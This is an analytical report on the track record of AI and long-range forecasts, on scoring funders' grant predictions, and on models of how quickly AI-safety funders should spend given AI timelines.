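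Forecasting transformative AI is harder than extending a benchmark trend for a year, because the forecaster must also decide what point on the trend corresponds to transformative AI, and no past case shows where that is. The benchmark may stop being useful before AI reaches that point. The maximum score on RE-Bench is estimated at about 1.8, so the benchmark cannot distinguish AI that has nearly mastered its tasks from AI that could run a research programme.

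AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a second survey, which adds questions about uplift to those on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The uplift questions would be a better test of the forecasts, because people with short and long timelines should disagree more about whether AI is speeding up its own development than about a test score. The survey's questions cover the period to the end of December 2026, so their answers are not yet settled.

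### Several years ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They were either superforecasters or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. Participants answered questions about the near and distant future in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

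By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely each group had thought the AI outcomes that occurred:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
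| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Good forecasters should expect some of their 10% events to happen, but not four out of four. The outcomes were not independent, though. All four scores rose because language models improved much faster than most people expected in 2022, so the errors were more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

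The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were closer on clean technology and further off on AI, as one would expect if they were simply more sceptical of rapid change. Such scepticism makes forecasts more accurate in some fields and less accurate in others, and one cannot tell from a good overall record which kind of field AI is.

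Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median did somewhat better than assuming no change, and no sign that it beat extending the trend.

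The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly, and assuming no change would have forecast them very badly. The result therefore gives little reason to assume no change in AI, and more reason to work out what the trend implies before asking why a particular case should be different.

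The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on catastrophe deserved more trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic about long-run threats, especially from AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either side's views. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, so the short-run results gave little reason to favour either side.

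That result is easy to overstate. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgement about AI. The two groups were also so similar in overall accuracy that a real connection would be hard to detect. The experts did better on the AI questions alone, which should give their views on AI risk some extra weight. It is unclear how much, because someone can correctly expect AI to improve quickly and still be wrong about whether it will escape human control.

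More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The 2030 answers will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk, but by then many organisations will already have made the decisions they wanted this information for.

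### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters roughly every month. In the results published in June 2026, the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, close to the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the superforecasters thought 80% likely. Nobody will be able to check these dates for a long time, but the accuracy of the panel's shorter-term forecasts gives some idea of how much to trust them.

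The longest 80% time horizon METR had reported was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts 3.4 and the public 3. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already in the range that experts and superforecasters expected. One model can be unusually good for its date, but the public's median forecast was already too low.

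The panel's answers also imply a sudden slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes log₂(8 / 3.4), or about 1.2 doublings, so the horizon would double only once in about three years. METR's 50% horizon had been doubling nearly twice a year. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, which is closer to the trend. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, and the trend might slow down. But an organisation that uses the experts' later dates should ask why the experts seem to expect such a slowdown.

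In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. If AI does so by the deadline, the forecast will have a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, no matter how many years early the success comes. An organisation that needs to know when to act would learn more from the same question asked about 2027, 2030 and 2035 than from a single distant deadline.

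The panel's forecasts have moved in the same direction as the time-horizon surprise. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found that all five kinds of forecaster it examined had shortened their timelines in recent years, though it rated none of them as especially reliable. If forecasters take full account of the evidence they have, their later revisions should be about as likely to lengthen timelines as to shorten them, so a long series of revisions in one direction suggests that they react too slowly. This is not proof, because one large surprise can move everyone the same way. Some revisions have also gone the other way, as when the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during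 2025 before shortening them again.

The meaning of a forecast also depends on what the panel was asked. In an early survey, panellists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match for reality. The institute's report described these predicted shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability, since someone who is certain that the moderate scenario will narrowly win might write 55%. The institute changed the wording. The question about artificial general intelligence also depends on a panel vote, but respondents gave the probability that the vote would pass.

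### Decades ahead

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether forecasts made ten or more years ahead are accurate enough to use. The foundation bases some of its grants on such forecasts. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts and commissioned a new study, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

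Many of the forecasts were too vague to check easily. In 1964, forecasters predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but they did not say whether this would include a machine that could pass an intelligence test and do nothing else, or one that played excellent chess. Forecasts that seem more precise could also be hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and researchers had to estimate the actual number because their sources gave figures for other years.

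Even the forecasts that people could check rarely came with probabilities, which makes it hard to judge their calibration. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but very overconfident if they were 90% confident. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a forecaster could build an excellent record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population would grow. In many cases nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

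Past predictions about AI have most of these problems. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range. The dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of those attributed to experts lay 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which supported the popular belief that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away. There was little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions with enough information to test it put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

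The best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. It was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that a column in the spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and Armstrong and Sotala had read it as showing whether the forecaster was an expert. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, the groups looked different:

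| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These differences do not show that any group was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to work on it, so researchers on general AI could have been optimistic before they became experts. The data are also sparse. After the correction, predictors still disagree widely and, outside the last group, still tend to choose dates 10 to 25 years away. Since the dates span about a century, AI Impacts concludes that many individual predictions must be wrong, but adds that the whole set could still be informative.

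The database included 15 predictions that had already failed, and these also clustered around 20 years ahead. They are weaker evidence against short timelines than they seem, because only predictions of early dates could have failed by 2012, however poor the reasoning behind later ones. Someone who followed the common habit in 2012 and predicted AI in 16 to 25 years would have chosen a date between 2028 and 2037, which many well-informed people now find plausible. If AI arrives then, that prediction will be correct even though it took no skill.

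Armstrong and Sotala's better argument is that people become good at judgements when they make many similar ones and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI is making a judgement about a machine that nobody has built, and usually gets no feedback. Forecasters can partly make up for this by dividing the problem into smaller ones and making interim predictions that they can check, as several groups in this field now do.

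The two authors also distinguished problems that people solve through steady work from those that require a new insight, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical conjecture. It is much harder to predict when problems of the second kind will be solved. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know how hard it is to foresee an insight. If AI can now supply such insights, forecasts of AI research based on how slowly people found them will tend to give dates that are too late.

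### The 25-year test

The best evidence about long-range forecasting comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a few dozen people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last ones came due in 2022. They counted people as experts if the subject was an important part of their professional work.

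| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Nuclear experts were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would go nuclear. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

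The study shows that some forecasts 25 years ahead can be useful, which some sceptics had thought impossible, but it was a small test under favourable conditions. Only four nuclear experts took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen things that change slowly and have known causes, and they describe the period as placid.

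Parts of AI forecasting may resemble the nuclear questions, because data centres and chip factories, like uranium plants, are large and take years to build, and specialists can watch them. Forecasting the date of transformative AI is different because the event has never happened, so there is no past rate to reason from. The researchers made sure their questions had such a rate by requiring at least 5% of their cases to change over 25 years.

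If the risk stays the same from one five-year period to the next, a 10% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. They found that most forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. These forecasters may have stuck too closely to their first number, or they may have expected the risk to fall. AI is improving quickly, so a constant rate is a poor assumption for it. But a planner who gives transformative AI a 10% chance within five years and 20% within 25 is assuming that it becomes much less likely after the first five years, and should be able to explain why.

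In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat in the next 25 years. Nuclear experts gave an average of 11% and the other forecasters 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened before 2007, and the experts did worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. This makes it hard to judge AI risk forecasts by their record, because until a catastrophe happens, the people who think it least likely will always have the best scores.

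The experts' better record also did not help with the more distant future. For the 100 years to 2097, they gave nuclear war a 40% chance and the others gave it 42%, so it hardly matters which group one trusts. Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes logarithmically, with a penalty of −ln(f) if an event with forecast probability f occurs. If a catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had given it 1% would score 4.6 and one who had given it 0.1% would score 6.9, whereas their Brier scores would be almost identical at 0.98 and 1.00. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a better reason not to dismiss small risks, but the two forecasters' scores are far apart only if the catastrophe happens.

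## Predictions attached to grants

By checking its forecasts about grants, a funder can learn within a year or two whether it understood the organisations it funds, whereas its forecast of transformative AI may take decades to check. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has asked staff for forecasts about individual grants since at least 2016. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, it at first encouraged predictions without trying very hard to make sure they could be checked later.

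### How the system worked

Open Philanthropy's grant investigators wrote an internal recommendation for each grant, with an optional section for predictions. The form suggested turning expectations or worries from the write-up into predictions. Each entry needed a probability, an event and a date. An investigator recommending a grant to Tidewater might have written "60%: Tidewater will have a test that catches nine in ten planted acts of sabotage, by 31 December 2027".

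*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives real examples. One investigator was 70% confident that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which is a forecast of the funder's own opinion.

Once a grant was approved, its predictions went into a database. The investigator marked each one true, false or "not assessed" when considering a renewal, or after the due date if there was no renewal. A dashboard then showed investigators how often the events they predicted had happened at each confidence level.

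Open Philanthropy hoped that attaching predictions to grants would make staff more accurate over time, but it had other reasons too. With a number, the person approving a grant knows whether "seems likely" means 55% or 90%. A written forecast also makes it harder to misremember what the funder expected of a grantee. And even if nobody can tell whether a grant made the world safer, the funder can still check whether its predictions came true.

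### The 2022 results

Prieto's analysis covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and global health, and gives no separate accuracy figure for AI. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. Of those, they had marked 743 true or false and 115 "not assessed", and the other 487 were overdue.

| Stated probability | Scored predictions | Came true |
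|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Staff predictions were well calibrated except above 90% confidence, where only five of eight came true. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 0.6% of the time. But these eight were only about 1% of the scored predictions, so correcting the error would hardly change the overall record.

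A commenter on the analysis noticed that the errors at both ends of the scale suggested overconfidence. Open Philanthropy responded by fitting a straight line to the calibration curve. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996, which suggests staff were mildly overconfident in general.

The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, and the combined forecasts on the website Metaculus averaged 0.150. Neither comparison is very fair, because the questions were different and forecasters on both platforms could update their answers.

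### Splitting the score

The average hides two quite different results. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides from that June, splits it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Uncertainty depends only on the share of predicted events that happened, b, and equals b × (1 − b). Here 382 of the 743 predictions came true, or 51%, so uncertainty is almost exactly 0.25. A forecaster who knew this average rate and gave it as the answer to every question would get the same score.

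Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. A value of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points. Resolution measures how far the rate at which events happened in each band of the table differs from the overall 51%. Higher resolution lowers the score because it reflects knowledge of which events will happen. Staff achieved a resolution of 0.037 out of a possible 0.25.

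Staff therefore knew how unsure they were, but could seldom tell successes from failures. About half of their scored predictions were above 40% and no higher than 70%, and 57% of those came true, so predictions in this range were not much more informative than a coin toss. Even perfect calibration would barely improve the score, lowering it to 0.213.

A resolution of 0.037 is still useful. A forecaster would get the same figure by sorting events into two equal groups, with 69% happening in one and 31% in the other. A funder that could sort proposals this well and funded the better half would have many more successes than one choosing at random. But Open Philanthropy's record doesn't show that its staff could do this, because they made predictions only about grants they were already recommending. They had presumably turned down many of the proposals most likely to fail, and the rest would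 be harder to tell apart.

The hope that practice would improve accuracy had also not come true. Prieto's slides report no sign that predictions were getting better over time.

### Would more than a few seconds help?

Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and Luke Muehlhauser suspected that this was why their resolution was low. People can become well calibrated by learning the limits of their own knowledge, and his 2016 article describes training that achieves this in a few hours. To improve resolution, they have to gather information about the subject and work out what it implies for the forecast.

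Investigators should already have much of that information, since Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical investigation as taking one to three months. Spending a few more minutes turning what they have learned into a probability might therefore be useful. A commenter raised another possibility, that staff chose to forecast what they were most unsure about. In that case extra time would help less, because nobody could have predicted many of these events well. The funder could test this by having investigators spend an hour on each of a random tenth of their predictions and comparing the scores with those of the rest.

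Prieto doubted that better scores would justify the time. Some staff did not find the predictions valuable, partly because the predictions had little connection to decisions. The Brier score gives every prediction equal weight, so correctly predicting that a grantee will hire a communications officer counts as much as correctly predicting that its research will succeed. Prieto suggested that investigators might spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy. In AI safety, one such question is whether companies will let outsiders test unreleased models, which affects Tidewater and any other grantee whose plan depends on that access.

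AI could reduce the effort of forecasting. In its request for proposals on forecasting, Coefficient Giving judged that AI forecasters were close to matching the pooled forecasts of non-expert humans, and expected them to catch up with the best superforecasters soon. An AI system could read a confidential write-up and produce its own probabilities before the investigator enters any. Large differences between its probabilities and the investigator's would show which predictions might be worth an hour of thought.

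### Why longer forecasts looked just as good

About half of the predictions had time horizons of two years or less, and 13% had horizons of four years or more. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones. This is surprising because accuracy fell at longer horizons in the Good Judgment Project and, to a lesser extent, on Metaculus.

This is probably because investigators chose their own questions and may have left out distant events that seemed hopeless to predict. On PredictionBook, where users also chose what to forecast, scores were even better for more distant events. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, the organisers set the questions.

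How far ahead a forecast looks can also be a poor measure of its difficulty. Suppose an investigator predicts that a three-year project will find a reliable way to detect sabotage. If the project takes four years, the forecast covers a longer period, but it is no harder to predict whether the method will work. The 2022 result is therefore no evidence that Open Philanthropy could forecast AI progress as well over five years as over one.

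### Who keeps the score

The investigator who made a prediction usually scored it too, because they were the grantee's main contact. Investigators could choose easy events or interpret vague ones in their own favour without realising it. Prieto worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it.

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with having other people suggest predictions, which would make it harder to choose only easy ones. But outsiders would need a lot of background to write or score predictions well. Much of that background is confidential, investigators have little time to explain it, and persistent requests for results could damage relations with grantees.

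The overdue predictions are a further problem because they are not a random sample. Many belonged to active grants that investigators would review only at renewal. If the 487 averaged a Brier score of 0.25, the combined figure would rise from 0.217 to 0.230. If they averaged 0.30, it would be 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. There is no particular reason to expect scores that bad, but the funder's advantage over that baseline is small enough for the missing scores to matter.

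Staff were asked for worries as well as expectations, but only 2% of their predictions were about bad outcomes. Predictions came true about as often as their probabilities implied, so staff do not seem to have been too optimistic in general. But the record contains little evidence about whether they could foresee harm, which matters for AI safety grants because some safety research may also help companies build more capable AI.

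### What happened after 2022

In February 2024 the funder had two full-time forecasting staff, Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto, who also ran its internal forecasting. Tereick (2024) promised in *New Grantmaking Program* occasional reports on this work, like the one from 2022. No later accuracy figures appear to be public. The Forecasting Fund, which grew out of this team's work, closed in March 2026.

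The practice seems to have survived. On a page about the closed fund, Coefficient Giving still says its grantmakers often make predictions about grant outcomes. It is less clear whether anyone still collects and scores these predictions across the organisation. *Grantmaking Process* covers write-ups, check-ins and renewals without mentioning predictions, though it is only an overview.

Grantmaking has also become faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes shorter investigations and fewer approvals. Investigators in a hurry can easily skip an optional section, but predictions that take seconds to write don't noticeably slow a grant down. Scoring them takes more work, and waiting until renewal to do it may now take too long. The funder's latest grant to Epoch AI lasts three years, so an investigator who waited for renewal might not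 score predictions about it until 2029, well after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Investigators commonly contact grantees every six months and could score short-range predictions then.

### Records at other funders

The closest comparison is with GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health and poverty rather than AI safety. It began making forecasts about its grants at about the same time as Open Philanthropy. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Unlikely events happened somewhat more often than predicted and likely ones somewhat less often, so GiveWell was also a little overconfident.

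GiveWell found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about how long work would take. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then, it did not have enough new data to update the estimate. An AI safety funder could easily make the same mistake by predicting what an evaluation will find without considering whether it will be finished in time.

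GiveWell has since begun comparing the expected and actual results of whole grants. Its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that one vaccination grant prevented about 8,000 deaths instead of the predicted 4,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as expected. The water programme's chlorine dispensers, however, had only about a third as many users as GiveWell had expected.

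The charity's own monitoring had shown much higher use. GiveWell became suspicious when a separate study that covered some of the same areas found far less chlorine in people's water. If GiveWell had relied on the charity's reports, it might have scored a prediction about use as true. AI safety funders face the same risk when they ask a grantee whether its research succeeded.

GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, believes that such systematic checks are extremely rare among funders. The smaller AI safety funders judge their work in other ways. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* says its track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, which is why its managers did not pass the name on to a new team. The new team has not promised scored predictions, but according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative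 AI Fund*, it will publish quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, and wants people to judge it by those.

Manifund gives individuals budgets to make grants of their own choosing, known as regrants. Its *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value, because a small share of grants produces most of the benefit. The leading example is $143,000 given in 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund treats the $143,000 as if it had been an investment and values it at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regrants.

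This is a reasonable objection to judging funders by a Brier score, because a funder could predict hundreds of routine milestones correctly and never back an organisation that mattered. But Manifund picked its examples after seeing how they turned out, and its valuation depends on how much money another funder later provided. Anyone who makes enough risky grants will have a few successes. Funders could address both problems by forecasting large successes in advance, for example by estimating a 5% chance that a grantee will have ten times its present budget within three years. To show skill at picking winners, they would have to give the eventual successes higher probabilities than other grantees.

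## How funders turn timelines into budgets

Besides choosing grants, a funder has to decide how much to give this year and how much to keep. Most of the money it still holds in 2029 will come too late if transformative AI arrives in 2028. But a funder that spends everything by 2028 will have nothing left for the years that matter most if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045.

Funders face the same problem when they divide up a single year's budget. A slow project with a 40% chance of producing results before transformative AI arrives has to be worth at least 2.5 times as much as a quick one that is certain to produce them in time (1 / 0.4). If the chance is 5%, it has to be worth 20 times as much.

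### Which work is worth more early

Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an hour of work can be worth far more in one decade than in another. The main reason to wait is that people see distant threats poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

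Other considerations favour starting early. A change of direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way. Skills and efficient organisations are useful for longer if people develop them sooner. Money and communities can grow, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in sequence, though he was least sure how much of a head start this requires. He concluded that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much.

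Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives an example of such growth. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The funder chose this example as one of its successes, so it is weak evidence of how early grants typically turn out.

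Ord's conclusion depended on a long wait for human-level AI. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, which left about 25 years for growth. At an invented growth rate of 25% a year, an hour of movement building becomes about 100 hours after 21 years but only about two after three years. Short timelines therefore remove most of the case for growth and much of the case for waiting until the threat is easier to see.

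Commenters argued for doing some research early even when timelines are long, partly because a field that does real research attracts people who want to do it rather than people who just like discussing it. Ord had already allowed for some early research, since it can also show whether a risk is credible.

### A two-period example

An invented example shows how the chance of early AI affects the split between now and later. A funder spends a share s of its money now and the rest in a later period. Returns follow a square root, so four times the money does twice as much good in either period. With probability p, AI arrives before the later period and only present spending counts. The expected value is:

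√s + (1 − p) × √(1 − s)

This is highest when the last dollar does as much expected good in one period as in the other, which gives:

s = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)²)

| Chance that only present spending counts | Best share to spend now | Share to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 61% | 39% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 96% | 4% |

The funder always saves some money for later, because the first dollars spent in any period do much more good than the last. But even a 20% chance of early AI raises the best share of the budget to spend now to well above half.

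The example assumes no investment returns. If savings doubled between the periods, the best share to spend now would fall to 44% for p = 0.2 and 67% for p = 0.5. The example also ignores what the funder might learn by waiting, the years organisations need to grow, money from other donors, and the limits on how quickly grantmakers can find good projects.

The probability p is also not quite the same as the chance that AI arrives early. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might want to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. If donors can do that, some of their savings would still be useful, and p would be lower than the chance they assign to early AI.

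### A fuller model of spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, let a single imaginary funder control all the money for AI risk and choose how much to spend each year. Spending buys either research or influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. Research and influence together determine S, how prepared the field is. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of a good outcome is:

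Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises:

U = ∫ Q(t) × f(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here f(t) describes the funder's timelines, and d is a discount rate for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. Returns diminish quickly. Cook estimates that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years.

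The table gives the best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year, lower than every figure in the table. The hard case has both the highest and the lowest rates because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, the field starts on the flat lower part of the curve, where a little more money achieves almost nothing. A funder with decades to spare does best by letting its capital grow until it can spend enough to get past this part, but if AGI is likely by 2030, there is no time to wait for that growth.

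The best spending schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39% in relative terms over spending a constant 4% a year, assuming medium difficulty and a median timeline of 2030. With hard difficulty and a 2050 median, the gain was under 2%. The choice of spending rate therefore mattered much more for people with short timelines than for some people with long ones.

Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close. Being able to spend 10% of its money in the last six months improved the result by 36%. This is a reason to keep a reserve, but the best schedule with an alarm also involved faster spending beforehand.

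These results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". One input, the starting capital, came from an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money, had $32.3 billion. Of this, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, the month after publication. The model assumed that capital would grow smoothly, by 20% a year at first, and could not represent such a loss.

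The model also leaves out any power to delay AGI and represents safety research by outsiders only crudely. Cook and Corlouer considered the crude treatment of outside research its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which donors still value money left over after AGI. Shorter timelines favoured faster spending there too, so the link between the two does not depend on assuming that leftover money is worthless.

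*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares short timelines, with a median of 2027, to medium ones, with a median of 2039. A funder that switches from near certainty in the medium timelines to near certainty in the short ones, and adjusts its spending to match, improves its result by about 40%. The opposite switch improves it by about 20%. If safety is hard, though, the most damaging mistake is to be wrongly confident in short timelines.

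Changes of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence made almost no difference. So a funder has little reason to redo its budget whenever a forecasting group moves its median by a few months. A change as large as the AI Futures Project's in November 2026 could justify redoing it, if the funder believes the new forecast.

AI companies face a similar choice with computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that shifts extra computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on. In the main version, this cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. In this model at least, not knowing which safety technology would work was a weak reason to wait, because committing the computing power early had little downside unless the safety work also made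 AI more capable.

### Coefficient Giving's budgets from 2024 to 2026

The field's largest funder has sped up much as these models would suggest for someone with shortening timelines. Coefficient Giving reports these commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding:

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion |

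Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes a lot of grantmakers' time at first and he would put longer-term growth ahead of a large total that year.

Coefficient Giving attributes the acceleration partly to shorter timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress in capabilities, coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. Berger described a similar change of mind. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, but in March he admitted that people with short timelines had predicted progress much more accurately than he had.

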